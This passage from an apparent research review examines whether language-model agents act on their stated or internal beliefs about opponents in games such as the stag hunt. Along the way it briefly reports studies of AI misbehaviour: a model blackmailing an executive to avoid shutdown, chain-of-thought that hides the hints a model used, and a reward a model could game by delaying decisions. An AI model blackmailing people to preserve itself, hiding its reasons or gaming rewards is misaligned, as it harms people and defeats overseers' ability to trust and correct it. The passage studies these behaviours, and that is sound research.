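In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues took the reasoning from one decision and placed it under the prompt of another, where the model had made a different move. They used 396 such pairs and cut the borrowed reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. The move that had originally followed the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move originally made under the prompt. Telling the model to disregard the borrowed reasoning changed its most probable move in only 5.8% of cases, so obedience to instructions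 can't fully explain the result.

The effect at the 10% cut is surprisingly large, given how undecided the model usually was that early. An uneven mix of moves among the pairs may have contributed, because the model leaned towards "right" even before it had reasoned. The borrowed text also contained everything the model had written about its position, route and options, so the experiment doesn't isolate the influence of any one belief.

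Edits to the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each token, had much weaker effects. Okcu and colleagues edited the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where they could predict from the hidden states how decided the model was. Adding a vector associated with a particular move (steering) produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of the same size. Replacing all the hidden states at those tokens with ones from another trace produced the other trace's move in at most 20.8% of cases. They caution that they tried only certain layers and kinds of edit, so the hidden states may still matter.

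The model's stated beliefs about its surroundings rarely changed when its favourite move did. In 46 decisions, Okcu and colleagues repeatedly asked the model six questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The favourite move changed 682 times, but any answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of these cases. The model may instead have revised its choice of the best route, which the six questions didn't cover. In three further decisions, it walked into a wall it had correctly reported.

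They also estimated beliefs from the hidden states and calculated how much expected value the model lost by not making the best move under those beliefs. This loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after, even though the estimated beliefs became vaguer. The calculation used position values fitted to the model's own choices, and these values predicted its moves better after reasoning (45.2%) than before (29.2%). The better fit may account for some of the drop in loss.

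### Instruction or evidence

*TriEx* prompted its poker agents to use their opponent profiles, so that instruction could explain even a clear effect of editing a profile. An agent can also treat an edit as new evidence about its opponent. If it reads in its prompt that the other hunter will choose Stag with probability 0.2, a sensible agent may assume that whoever wrote this knows something not shown in the record of past rounds. It should then choose Hare, whether or not it normally acts on its own written beliefs.

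The first control to add is a neutral sentence, such as "I should think carefully about the other hunter", inserted in the same place as the edited belief. If this sentence changes the move as often as the edit does, the edited number isn't what changes the move. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses a similar control for a model that decides whether to intervene. It compares the model's complete reasoning with truncated reasoning and with neutral filler, to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having any reasoning text at all.

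Rewording provides another baseline. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) includes a placebo edit that preserves the meaning of a problem and should leave the answer unchanged. For the hunter, 0.6 could become "three times in five". If this rewording changes the move in 10% of runs and replacing 0.6 with 0.2 changes it in 12%, the new belief has very little effect beyond that of rewording.

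Neither control shows whether the agent treats the number as an instruction or as evidence. To test this, the experimenter can change where the number appears to come from. If the experimenter states in the prompt that the 0.2 came from a random draw, an agent that treats it as evidence should ignore it, while an agent that follows the text will still switch. The experimenter can also write the number into the agent's own reply, as Xie and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-7B, so that it looks less like outside information.

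### Beliefs that contradict the record

A belief edit leaves the history unchanged, so the new belief often contradicts what the agent can see. If the other hunter chose Stag in six of the last ten rounds, an agent may reject an inserted 0.25 probability of Stag as a mistake and keep hunting stag. This sensible choice doesn't show that the agent's own beliefs have no effect. Another agent may switch to Hare because the contradiction confused it, not because it acted on the new belief.

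An edit of the same size that doesn't cross the threshold helps to identify the confused agent. Raising the belief from 0.6 to 0.95 contradicts the record about as much as lowering it to 0.25, since each edit moves it by 0.35, but only the lower value falls below the threshold of one third. An agent that uses the belief should switch only after the downward edit, while one that reacts to the contradiction may switch after either.

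An experimenter can also choose a record that supports both beliefs. If the other hunter chose Stag in four of the last ten rounds, 0.4 and 0.3 are both reasonable estimates, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. But the agent then has little to gain or lose from its choice, because Stag's expected payoff is 1.2 or 0.9, compared with 1 for Hare. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 would make these differences larger without moving the threshold.

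Removing the record from the prompt would avoid the contradiction, but the agent would then have only the written belief to base its action on. The experiment would therefore show that the agent can use a written belief, but not whether it does so when it can also read the record.

### Beliefs that give away the move

Okcu and colleagues' sentence named the move outright. A belief can have almost the same effect without saying what the agent should do. In a stag hunt, the best reply is to match the other hunter's move, so an agent that reads "the other hunter will probably choose Hare" and repeats the last move mentioned will look as though it has worked out a best response.

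To control for copying, the experimenter can give the agent a belief that doesn't state its best move. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent told to expect Rock must work out that it should play Paper. In hide-and-seek, the experimenter can give the same prediction to both roles. An agent that merely copies the predicted place will fail as a hider, because it will hide where it expects the seeker to look.

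In a stag hunt, the experimenter can keep the written belief fixed and change the payoffs. With a belief of 0.5 that the other hunter will choose Stag, Stag has an expected payoff of 1.5, so it is the better move when Hare is worth 1 but not when Hare is worth 2. An agent that combines its belief with the payoffs should switch moves between these games. Switching alone doesn't prove that the agent used the written 0.5, because an agent with an unstated estimate near one half would also switch. The experimenter can then change the written belief to 0.8, which makes Stag the better move in both games.

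These controls will not rule out some shortcuts, such as "do what the opponent doesn't expect" in hide-and-seek. Using several games with different payoffs makes it harder for one such rule to work in all of them.

### Hints, mistakes and missing sentences

Researchers have tested written reasoning outside games in similar ways since 2023, and some of their methods would work for opponent models. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a hint to a prompt, such as a remark that somebody thinks the answer is A, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. The reasoning counts as unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three small models. Among the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of the reasoning counted as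 unfaithful.

They argue that this confuses false reasoning with incomplete reasoning. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases when they replaced the same passages with an ellipsis, and in one setting it changed in 60%. The text had influenced those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

In a test of opponent models, the hint could be a spectator's remark that the other hunter is unreliable. An agent that reacts to the remark without mentioning it has explained its reasons incompletely. Its written prediction might still determine its move, because the remark may have influenced the move by lowering the number the agent wrote. We therefore can't tell from the hint test whether the agent acts on its stated opponent model.

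Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning itself. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and tried four kinds of edit:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from it.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
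- They reworded the reasoning.

The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from having more tokens to process. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the benefit didn't depend on the exact phrasing either.

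All four edits are easy to adapt to a game. An experimenter can stop the agent before it writes its prediction, replace the prediction with a wrong one, replace it with dots, or reword it. Inserting a wrong prediction is closest to a belief edit. In most games, the experimenter can also calculate the best move after the change, and so count the switches that the new belief justifies.

Lanham and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on written reasoning when they can't solve a problem without it. If so, a test in a simple stag hunt could underestimate how much an agent relies on its opponent model in a harder game. But the pattern isn't reliable, because on one set of logic questions reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except the algebra problems. Recent work also finds that accuracy is a poor guide to whether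 a model relies on its reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) reports that a model can reason faithfully to a wrong answer, or reach a right one that its reasoning doesn't support. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) found that some correct answers to school maths problems depended on the written steps and others didn't.

A model can also be trained to pass a test of dependence. *Why2Speak* describes a reward of 1 for a correct decision, or 1.3 if the decision is correct and the model would have decided differently had its reasoning been cut short. A model might get the higher reward by postponing its decision, without reasoning any better. Testing a model trained this way for dependence will partly measure the effect of that training.

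The result can also depend on whether the model is allowed to keep writing after the edit. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared two measures on 20 solutions to hard maths problems by the same 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that played the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first measure required the model to answer before and after each sentence. The second had the model rewrite the solution from the start of a sentence 100 times, and compared the final answers when the new sentence had a different meaning.

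Calculations had the largest effect when the model had to answer immediately, but sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when it could continue. A calculation may change the current answer even if an earlier plan made that calculation inevitable. Similarly, a written prediction of 0.2 may change what the hunter favours at that moment, even if an earlier decision to "play it safe" had already made both the low prediction and the choice of Hare likely. Both the immediate preference and the final move are therefore worth measuring.

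### Text the model would never have written

An inserted belief may be one that the model would never have produced at that point. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters in a scenario where the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Some models blackmail the executive. The researchers tried to prevent this by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan.

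Sentences written by hand, taken from another model or copied from the same model's reasoning in a different run had average effects close to zero. The researchers then had the model write many possible next sentences and chose one with the intended meaning. These sentences had larger effects and, for some kinds of sentence, eliminated the blackmail. Tests that use unfamiliar text can therefore make reasoning look less important than it is.

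Handwritten sentences had large effects in Okcu and colleagues' grid world, but those sentences named a move, and the model had to answer at once. Macar and colleagues mostly raised a doubt and let the model keep reasoning, which gave it a chance to ignore the inserted sentence or argue against it.

The advantage of sampled text may also depend on the task. In the blackmail scenario, the next lines of reasoning showed no reaction to 11% of the sampled sentences and 25% of the handwritten ones. In maths problems, they showed no reaction to 32% of the sampled sentences and 9% of the handwritten ones. It would be sensible to try both kinds of sentence with opponent models.

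Models can sometimes tell that text isn't theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' replies that argued against their usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions and never denied writing its own text. Models also often returned to their usual answer without saying anything was wrong. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. An agent that returns to Stag after an inserted 0.2 may therefore be resisting the edit, and its own 0.6 may still have affected its choice.

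Sampling the replacement text from the model itself avoids most of this problem. In the stag hunt, the experimenter can stop the agent just before it writes its probability and let it finish 100 times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it writes a probability above one third in 70 runs and chooses Stag in 63 of them (90%). In the other 30 runs, it writes a lower probability and chooses Stag in 6 (20%). The text before the number is the same in all 100 runs, so it can't explain the difference. The agent wrote every number itself, and the runs differ only because its tokens are sampled at random.

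If the record is so clear that all 100 probabilities fall on the same side of the threshold, the experimenter has no second group to compare. The runs must also differ only in the number when the experimenter sorts them. If the agent writes "0.2, so Hare is safer" in one step, the stated reply, Hare, may affect the action more than the probability does.

Another difficulty is that the agent may write a deleted belief again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues resampled the text until an idea stopped coming back. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence made almost no difference to the final decision. Like this stated reason, an opponent model that an agent writes down might barely affect its move. One weakness of the method is that runs in which an idea never returns may have taken a different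 course for other reasons.

### How much of the history's influence passes through the belief?

These controls help show whether a written belief affects the move. To measure how much it matters, the experimenter has to compare its influence with the record's. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats written reasoning as a mediator between a problem and its answer. The problem can have an indirect effect on the answer through the reasoning and a direct effect by any other route. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that reason before acting, and notes that checking it requires changing the reasoning because observed traces alone are not enough.

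For opponent models, the experimenter can combine two records of past rounds with two written beliefs. The other hunter usually chose Stag in the cooperative record and Hare in the hostile one. The agent first plays with each record and writes a belief. The experimenter then swaps the beliefs and runs all four combinations many times. The table gives invented numbers for how likely each of three agents is to choose Stag.

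| Record | Written belief | Agent influenced by both | Agent that uses only the belief | Agent that ignores the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cooperative | Hostile | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Hostile | Cooperative | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hostile | Hostile | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without the two swapped combinations, the three agents would look identical. For the agent influenced by both, starting from the hostile record and hostile belief:

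total effect = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

indirect effect = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30

direct effect = 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45

interaction = 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.05

The total effect is the change when both the record and the written belief become cooperative. The indirect effect of 0.30 is the influence that passes through the written opponent model, measured by keeping the record hostile but giving the agent the belief it would have written after a cooperative record. The direct effect of 0.45 is the influence of the record while the written belief stays hostile. The interaction of 0.05 is the extra increase when both change, perhaps because a prediction of cooperation influences the agent more when the record supports it.

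The split depends on the starting point. If the experimenter starts from the cooperative record and belief, replacing only the belief lowers the probability of Stag by 0.35, from 0.90 to 0.55. Replacing only the record lowers it by 0.50. The belief accounts for about 44% of the total effect, compared with 38% from the hostile starting point. These percentages could differ much more if the record and belief interacted more strongly, so a study should publish all four probabilities.

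Small interactions are also hard to measure. With 100 runs of each combination, the standard error of the interaction in this example would be about 0.08, which is larger than the interaction. Reducing the standard error to an acceptable 0.025, half the interaction's size, would take about 1,070 runs of each combination. The indirect effect of 0.30 would be clear with 100.

Zaman and Srivastava used this kind of comparison for hints in multiple-choice questions. They measured how much the probability of the hinted answer rose when they added only the hint, and when they added only the reasoning the model had written in response to it. In three small models given a professor's opinion as the hint, the reasoning alone clearly raised that probability on every set of questions, even though it didn't appear to mention the hint. But the language model that checked for mentions was unreliable, so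 some of the reasoning may have mentioned the hint.

The relative size of the two effects varied. Direct effects were larger for Gemma 3 4B on two sets of questions, and indirect effects were larger for Llama 3 8B on two sets. With a hint that revealed the answer in the prompt's formatting code, the direct effect was usually larger. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written in response to that hint made the hinted answer less likely. Results for opponent models may also vary, since an agent could rely on its written prediction in one game and on the record in another.

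In a game, the swapped text has to contain only the belief. If the agent writes "0.9, because the other hunter chose Stag in nine of ten rounds", the swapped text also includes part of the record, and the measured indirect effect will be too large. Swapping only the number avoids this. But if the agent wrote earlier reasoning about the other hunter and the experimenter leaves it in place, the influence of that reasoning will count as part of the direct effect. The swapped combinations also contradict the record by design, so an agent that resists the contradiction will seem to rely less on its beliefs than it normally does.

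Even if the record has a large direct effect on the agent's actions, the agent may still be using an opponent model, because the direct effect includes the influence of any estimate the agent doesn't write down.

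## Do the model's hidden states hold a different opponent model from the written one?

If an agent acts on an unwritten estimate of the other player, that estimate must exist in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for opponent models in the hidden states of three open language models. They found more accurate information about the other players there than in the models' answers to direct questions. The models made poor use of both when they played.

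### How a probe reads a hidden state

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one quantity from hidden states. In the stag hunt, the researcher would choose each partner's true probability of hunting stag, run thousands of games, and save the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before it picks a move. The probe then learns weights W and b that turn this hidden state h into an estimate:

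estimate = softmax(W × h + b)

Softmax converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model's. The researcher then tests the probe on games left out of training.

If the probe is accurate, the hidden state contains information about the partner, but the model may not use that information when it chooses an action. For example, a hidden state may encode whether the prompt is in English or French, which is irrelevant to whether to hunt stag.

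A probe may produce an estimate that the model itself never computed. Suppose the hidden state records the last ten moves separately, and six of them were Stag. A probe can give each Stag a weight of 0.1 and add the weights to get 0.6.

Comparing the probe's predictions with predictions from the public record helps detect this. *IRumAI* (2026) made such a comparison for a neural network that plays the card game Indian Rummy and is not a language model. A linear probe identified 47.2% of the cards in the opponent's hand, compared with 37.3% for a method that treats all unseen cards as equally likely. The difference probably comes from clues such as which cards the opponent picked up or discarded. But the probe might be combining those clues, rather than the network.

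### What the models knew and what they stated

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, two players each choose A or B. The opponent has a fixed probability of choosing A, and the agent sees up to 30 past rounds.
- A larger version of Kuhn poker has three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- In The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word. The fourth, the chameleon, knows only a list of 16 candidates. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

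Sobotka and colleagues prompted the models to answer with only the move. They trained probes to predict hidden facts from the models' hidden states just before the answer, then asked the models about the same facts in separate queries.

| Game | Hidden fact | Test games | More accurate source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | Opponent's probability of each move | 800 | Probe |
| Matrix games | Equilibrium strategies | 800 | Probe |
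| Larger Kuhn poker | Opponent's card | 400 | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | 230 | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | 230 | Model's stated answer |

The probes beat both random guessing and a baseline that always guesses the most common value (or the average), while the stated answers sometimes barely improved on that baseline. The paper shows these differences in charts without printed values.

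The secret word is an exception, but the reason may be technical. Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the hidden state matched the model's own internal vector for each candidate word, instead of training a probe. This method is cruder than a probe, so it may have missed information about the word that the hidden state held.

In the matrix games, the probes had an advantage. Each learned from 2,600 games with the correct answers, while the language model had only its prompt. The question's wording may also have mattered, because it asked for the opponent's "most likely" strategy. If the opponent has played one round and chosen A, the most likely strategy is to choose A every time. But these opponents' probabilities of choosing A were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that answer would be wrong by 0.33 on average. A trained probe can learn to answer 0.67, which would be wrong by only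 0.20 on average. A model that answered the question literally would therefore look less accurate than the probe, although the difference shrinks as more rounds are played.

The opponent's strategy was also easy to estimate without a language model. A linear predictor given only the payoffs, the past moves and the round number did almost as well as the probe of Llama. So Llama's hidden states may have held just a record of the moves, and the probe may have estimated the strategy by counting them.

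The evidence for a real opponent model is stronger when the prompt describes two possible types of opponent. One type might choose A with probability 0.28 and the other with 0.63, and the agent has to infer which it faces. The linear predictor did no better than chance here, but the probe did clearly better, and the same was true for the equilibrium strategies. Neither quantity is a simple sum over the visible record, so Llama had probably computed something about them itself.

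Sobotka and colleagues also measured how easily a probe can learn the type. They calculated how many bits it would take to send the correct types to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that learns slowly makes more early mistakes, which add bits. At the best layer, the hidden states reduced the number of bits by almost half for Llama and Qwen, but only by about a sixth for gpt-oss.

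The decoded estimates became less responsive to new evidence as a game went on. Llama's changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. In the example with 0.28 and 0.63, one more A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25. If the log-odds changed by half as much as they should, the odds would be multiplied by only 1.5. The models' stated beliefs also followed the evidence less closely over time.

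### Pushing the hidden state towards another opponent

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, a researcher has to change it. Steering does this while the model runs:

new hidden state = old hidden state + c × v

Here v is the added vector and c sets its strength. Sobotka and colleagues used the probe's own weights for v and tried five strengths from 1 to 20. A hidden-state version of a belief edit in the stag hunt would push the hidden state towards a low probability of Stag, while the prompt still showed a cooperative record, to see whether the agent switched to Hare.

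Sobotka and colleagues used the model's behaviour in a game where the new belief was true as the target. In matrix games, steering brought the probabilities of the two moves closer to the target in about 70% of 300 trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the larger game of Kuhn poker, the figure for gpt-oss was about 50%. Steering towards a different secret word in The Chameleon also had no effect beyond chance, which they attribute to the cruder vector they had to use there.

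The 70% is how often the model moved in the right direction, however small the change. Suppose an agent hunts stag with probability 0.9, and would do so with probability 0.1 if its partner were unreliable. Steering that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.88 counts as a success, just like steering that lowers it to 0.1.

On the other hand, even an ideal player might not score much above 70%. The payoffs in these matrix games were random numbers from 0 to 10, so against either opponent move, the agent's A is better than its B half of the time. A is therefore better against both moves in a quarter of games, and B is better against both in another quarter. In half of all games, the agent can choose correctly without knowing anything about its opponent. The paper's sample prompt shows one of these games, in which B yields 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's move, and A yields only 4.2 or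 4.4.

In a game where a new belief about the opponent shouldn't change the move, the target is almost the same as the starting point, so any tiny shift has about an even chance of counting as closer. If half the games were like this and steering worked perfectly in the other half, the total would be about 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. If the steering trials included such games, the published 70% is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use its belief than it first appears.

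### The payoffs that the models missed

Sobotka and colleagues' main evidence, which does not rely on steering, comes from 1,000 matrix games. In each game, they calculated the best response to the decoded belief and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games for all three models.

That comparison can count very small losses, because it scored the model on the probabilities it gave to both moves, and a best response puts all of its probability on one. A hunter who believes that q is 0.6 and chooses Stag with probability 0.99 expects 1.792 points, compared with 1.8 for always choosing Stag. This game would count as one in which the best response scored higher, although the hunter almost always makes the right move. Sobotka and colleagues report that their conclusion holds when they score only the model's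 most probable move.

The size of the loss is more informative. Llama closed only 34.4% of the distance between the average payoff of random play and the highest payoff possible. Best responses to its decoded beliefs would have gained 96.2% of what remained:

0.344 + 0.962 × (1 − 0.344) ≈ 0.975

So they would have closed about 97.5% of the whole distance. If a mistake loses about the same amount in every game, an agent that picks the better move 67% of the time would close 34.4% of that distance. Random play picks the better move 50% of the time.

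Best responses to the models' *stated* beliefs would also have earned higher payoffs than the models' own play. This result comes closest to testing written opponent models because it needs no probe. But the belief and the move came from separate queries, as in Kingston and colleagues' experiments, so the result can't show whether a belief written before the move would have guided that move.

The missed payoffs could also have come from something other than a failure to use a belief. In about half of these games, one move was better whatever the opponent did, so a model that chose the other move had failed to compare the payoffs. And since the linear predictor estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, a program that only counted past moves would have earned nearly as much as the best responses to the decoded beliefs. The models clearly had information that they failed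 to exploit, but it may have been just the record of past moves.

The newer GPT-5.4 mini did much better in the simplest games. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to its hidden states, so Sobotka and colleagues could test only its stated beliefs, in 300 games. With two moves per player, best responses to those beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in just 8.5% of games. With three moves, the figure was 28.1%. A larger choice makes mistakes more likely by chance, but this doesn't account for the whole increase. If we count the remaining games as consistent and apply the usual correction, GPT-5.4 mini scores

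(0.915 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.83 with two moves

(0.719 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.58 with three moves

These scores are probably too high, because a move that contradicts the stated belief still counts as consistent if its payoff is at least as high.

### Putting the decoded belief into words

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded beliefs into the models' prompts. This changed the models' play a great deal but did not consistently raise their payoffs across the three kinds of game.

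In the matrix games, inaccurate beliefs can't be the main reason for the payoff shortfall, at least for Llama, because best responses to the same beliefs would have earned close to the highest possible payoff. The models reacted to the written beliefs without working out the best response to them. GPT-5.4 did benefit when Xie and colleagues gave it true beliefs in hide-and-seek, but that game allows a fixed shortcut, and no such shortcut works in the matrix games, where payoffs change at random from game to game.

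The models also preferred the label A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but when B was the best response, its probability was much lower and varied widely. The preference stayed with the letter A even when B was listed first. The decoded and stated beliefs were about equally accurate under different labels, so the letters affected the models' choices but not their estimates of the opponent.

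This preference alone could produce a loss as large as Llama's. An agent that gives the better move a probability of 0.90 when its label is A and 0.44 when its label is B averages 0.67, which matches the level calculated above. Such an agent could have an excellent opponent model and use it, but still strongly favour one letter. An experimenter can largely remove this problem by running every game under both labellings and averaging the results.

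Stating the belief in the prompt weakened the preference for A. GPT-5.4 mini preferred B instead. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they moved, showed little preference for either letter. Claude's reasoning included beliefs about the opponent's strategy. That fits the idea that writing a belief down helps a model act on it, but writing about the payoffs could have had the same effect.

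### Better moves against opponents that were harder to identify

Sobotka and colleagues varied how hard it was to work out the opponent's type and found that the agents played worse where a probe could read the type more easily. If the agents chose their moves by first identifying the opponent, they should have played better there.

| What distinguishes the two types | Accuracy of the probe for the type | Best responses by the larger models |
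|---|---|---|
| One known strategy each | Above 0.75 | In between |
| Two known strategies each, for red and blue rounds | Below 0.65 | Least frequent |
| Payoffs only, from which the agent has to derive the strategies | The same or lower, sometimes near 0.5 | Most frequent (0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen) |

With two types, guessing is right half the time. A more flexible, nonlinear probe also became less accurate after the first row, so the decline doesn't seem to result from using a linear probe. The accuracies in the table come from prompts that left out the payoffs in the first two conditions, but all the prompts used to count best responses included them.

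One explanation is that the models chose their moves directly from the record of play, without identifying the partner's type. Suppose that in the stag hunt, a trusting partner chooses Stag 80% of the time and a cautious one 50% of the time. After six Stags in ten rounds, it is hard to tell which type the partner is. But Stag is the best response to both, because each chooses Stag more than a third of the time. An agent that responds to what the partner usually does will play well, and a probe for the partner's type may find nothing.

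An agent could take that path without modelling the opponent's *type*, but it may still estimate how often the partner will choose Stag, which is all that a best response requires. Sobotka and colleagues offer the direct path only as a hypothesis. They also suggest that the extra strategies in the first two prompts may have misled the models, which would explain why the third prompt was easier.

An even simpler reason may be that the opponents in the third condition had strategies derived from an equilibrium. When an equilibrium requires a player to choose at random between two moves, the probabilities are such that the other player does equally well with either reply. In the paper's sample prompt, the agent's move A earns 3.7 against A and 9.1 against B, while its move B earns 8.5 against A and 4.2 against B. The first type of opponent would choose A with probability 0.505, so both of the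 agent's moves would average about 6.37 and either would be a best response.

The result would therefore depend heavily on how the program scored these ties. If it counted A as the best response in a tie, a model that prefers the letter A would score well without using information about its opponent. In games where the equilibrium opponent always makes the same move, the right reply is easy to see from the record. In both cases, agents would need a type model less in the third condition than in the other two, so their high scores there don't show whether they would have used one in a game that required it.

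### An unused belief or the wrong vector?

Steering may have only a weak effect because the model holds a belief about its opponent but makes little use of it when choosing, or because the steering vector captures only part of the belief the model acts on.

The best direction for reading a quantity can be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose one number in the hidden state is the belief plus an unrelated disturbance d, and another number is d alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. When the belief naturally rises by 1, only the first number changes. Steering along the probe's weights also lowers the second number by 1, which creates a hidden state the model might never produce itself. A weak or strange reaction to that state wouldn't show that the model ignores the belief.

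Sobotka and colleagues reply that the second explanation doesn't undermine their claim. They define an internal belief as an accurate estimate that a linear probe can read where the model selects its action, and they don't assume that the model uses it. If the model acts on another representation that doesn't draw on this estimate, it still leaves good information unused, which they count as one way the link between belief and action can fail. They add that the model's later components also begin with linear operations on the hidden state, so anything a linear probe can read is available to them too. They also note that the payoff comparison doesn't depend on steering.

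This is a good defence of the claim that the models could have played better with the information they had. It doesn't show that they formed an opponent model and then ignored it, because the probe itself may have estimated the opponent's strategy from the recorded moves. In that case, the models would have no belief about the strategy for steering to change.

Sobotka and colleagues also traced the information through the layers. In Llama, the opponent's type suddenly became readable at around layer 30, and the model's coming move became easier to predict at layers 35 to 40. The type remained readable in later layers, so the information was still there when the model chose its move. This order fits a model that identifies its opponent and then decides, but the identification and the decision could also develop separately, as belief and action could in the Prisoner's Dilemma reasoning traces.

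A simple correlation also can't show whether the models acted on their decoded beliefs. Across games, Llama's and Qwen's decoded beliefs about the opponent had a correlation below 0.15 with their own moves. But the payoffs changed in every game, so the same belief could make A the better move in one game and B in the next. Even a player that always chose the best move given its beliefs would show a correlation near zero.

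### Other ways to read and change a belief

Research on stories has found that steering can change what a model says about other people's beliefs. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained separate probes for what is true in a story and for what its main character believes. The probes could read what was true from many of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, but could not read the character's belief from most of them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, steering along the probes' directions changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the probe had not been trained on. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) also found heads from which a probe could read a character's beliefs, in models that process video.

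Steering that improves a model's answers about beliefs can also change other things in the model. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered Gemma 3 4B and raised its accuracy on 1,000 questions about beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. Their probes for 45 kinds of mental activity showed more emotional content and less questioning in the steered model. Steering an agent in a game could likewise change more than its model of the opponent.

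Two other methods do not use a linear probe. *CoSToM* (2026) takes the hidden state of a model that has read a dialogue and inserts it into a second copy, which then answers a question about a speaker's belief, desire or intention. This can reveal information in forms that a linear probe would miss, although the second copy may do some of the inference itself. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) first proposes an algorithm in which the model numbers the characters, objects and states in order of appearance, stores each state under its character and object, and looks it up when a question arrives. The researchers then test whether these steps correspond to the model's hidden states. With a similar account of how a model plays a game, an experimenter would know where to intervene between the record and the move.

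Experiments outside opponent modelling show that edits to hidden states can change play considerably. In a dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another, who has no move. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced some of a model's internal features under a selfish prompt with their values under a generous one, and its giving shifted strongly toward generosity. In The Chameleon, *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found a direction in the hidden states for how much a clue conceals, and steering along it improved play more than instructions did. Both edits changed the agent's own tendencies, so neither shows that editing a belief about another player would affect play as much. Okcu and colleagues' edits in their grid world had little effect on the chosen move.

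Networks that learn a single game provide better evidence that a decoded quantity can drive a move. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes studies of the chess program Leela and of a network that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In both cases, researchers decoded moves well in advance and affected what the network did by changing its hidden states. But the decoded moves were the network's own plans, and Sokoban has no opponent. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) extends the approach to poker with a transformer trained on records of hands. The paper's hypothesis is that editing the decoded belief about a rival's cards will predictably shift the action the transformer outputs. That experiment would be close to the one opponent modelling needs, but a network that predicts poker records may use its beliefs differently from a chatbot that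 reads the rules in a prompt.

Hidden states may also contain ideas about an opponent that don't appear in the reasoning trace. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube looked for these in their Prisoner's Dilemma games with the Jacobian lens. This method estimates how a small change at one layer would, on average, affect the model's final layer at the same token and later ones. It uses this estimate to list the words that a hidden state makes more likely. They report that ideas such as exploitation and punishment appear in the early and middle layers even when the model doesn't write about them. In one round against tit-for-tat, they examined the hidden states 605 tokens before the model first wrote "exploit".

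A reader of that trace would have learned of the worry late, and in other rounds would not have learned of it at all. But the words the lens finds in a hidden state are words the model is disposed to write, and they may influence the choice to defect no more than a written prediction does. An experimenter could test this by suppressing the direction for "exploit" and checking whether the agent cooperates more often.

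## If the written model does change the move, is the agent modelling a mind?

If a belief edit makes the agent switch to the new best response, the written text affects the move, but it may describe only the opponent's habits. "The seeker usually looks left" and "the seeker thinks I'm on the left" can lead a hider to the same place, though only the second attributes a belief to the seeker.

### A habit, a forecast and a belief

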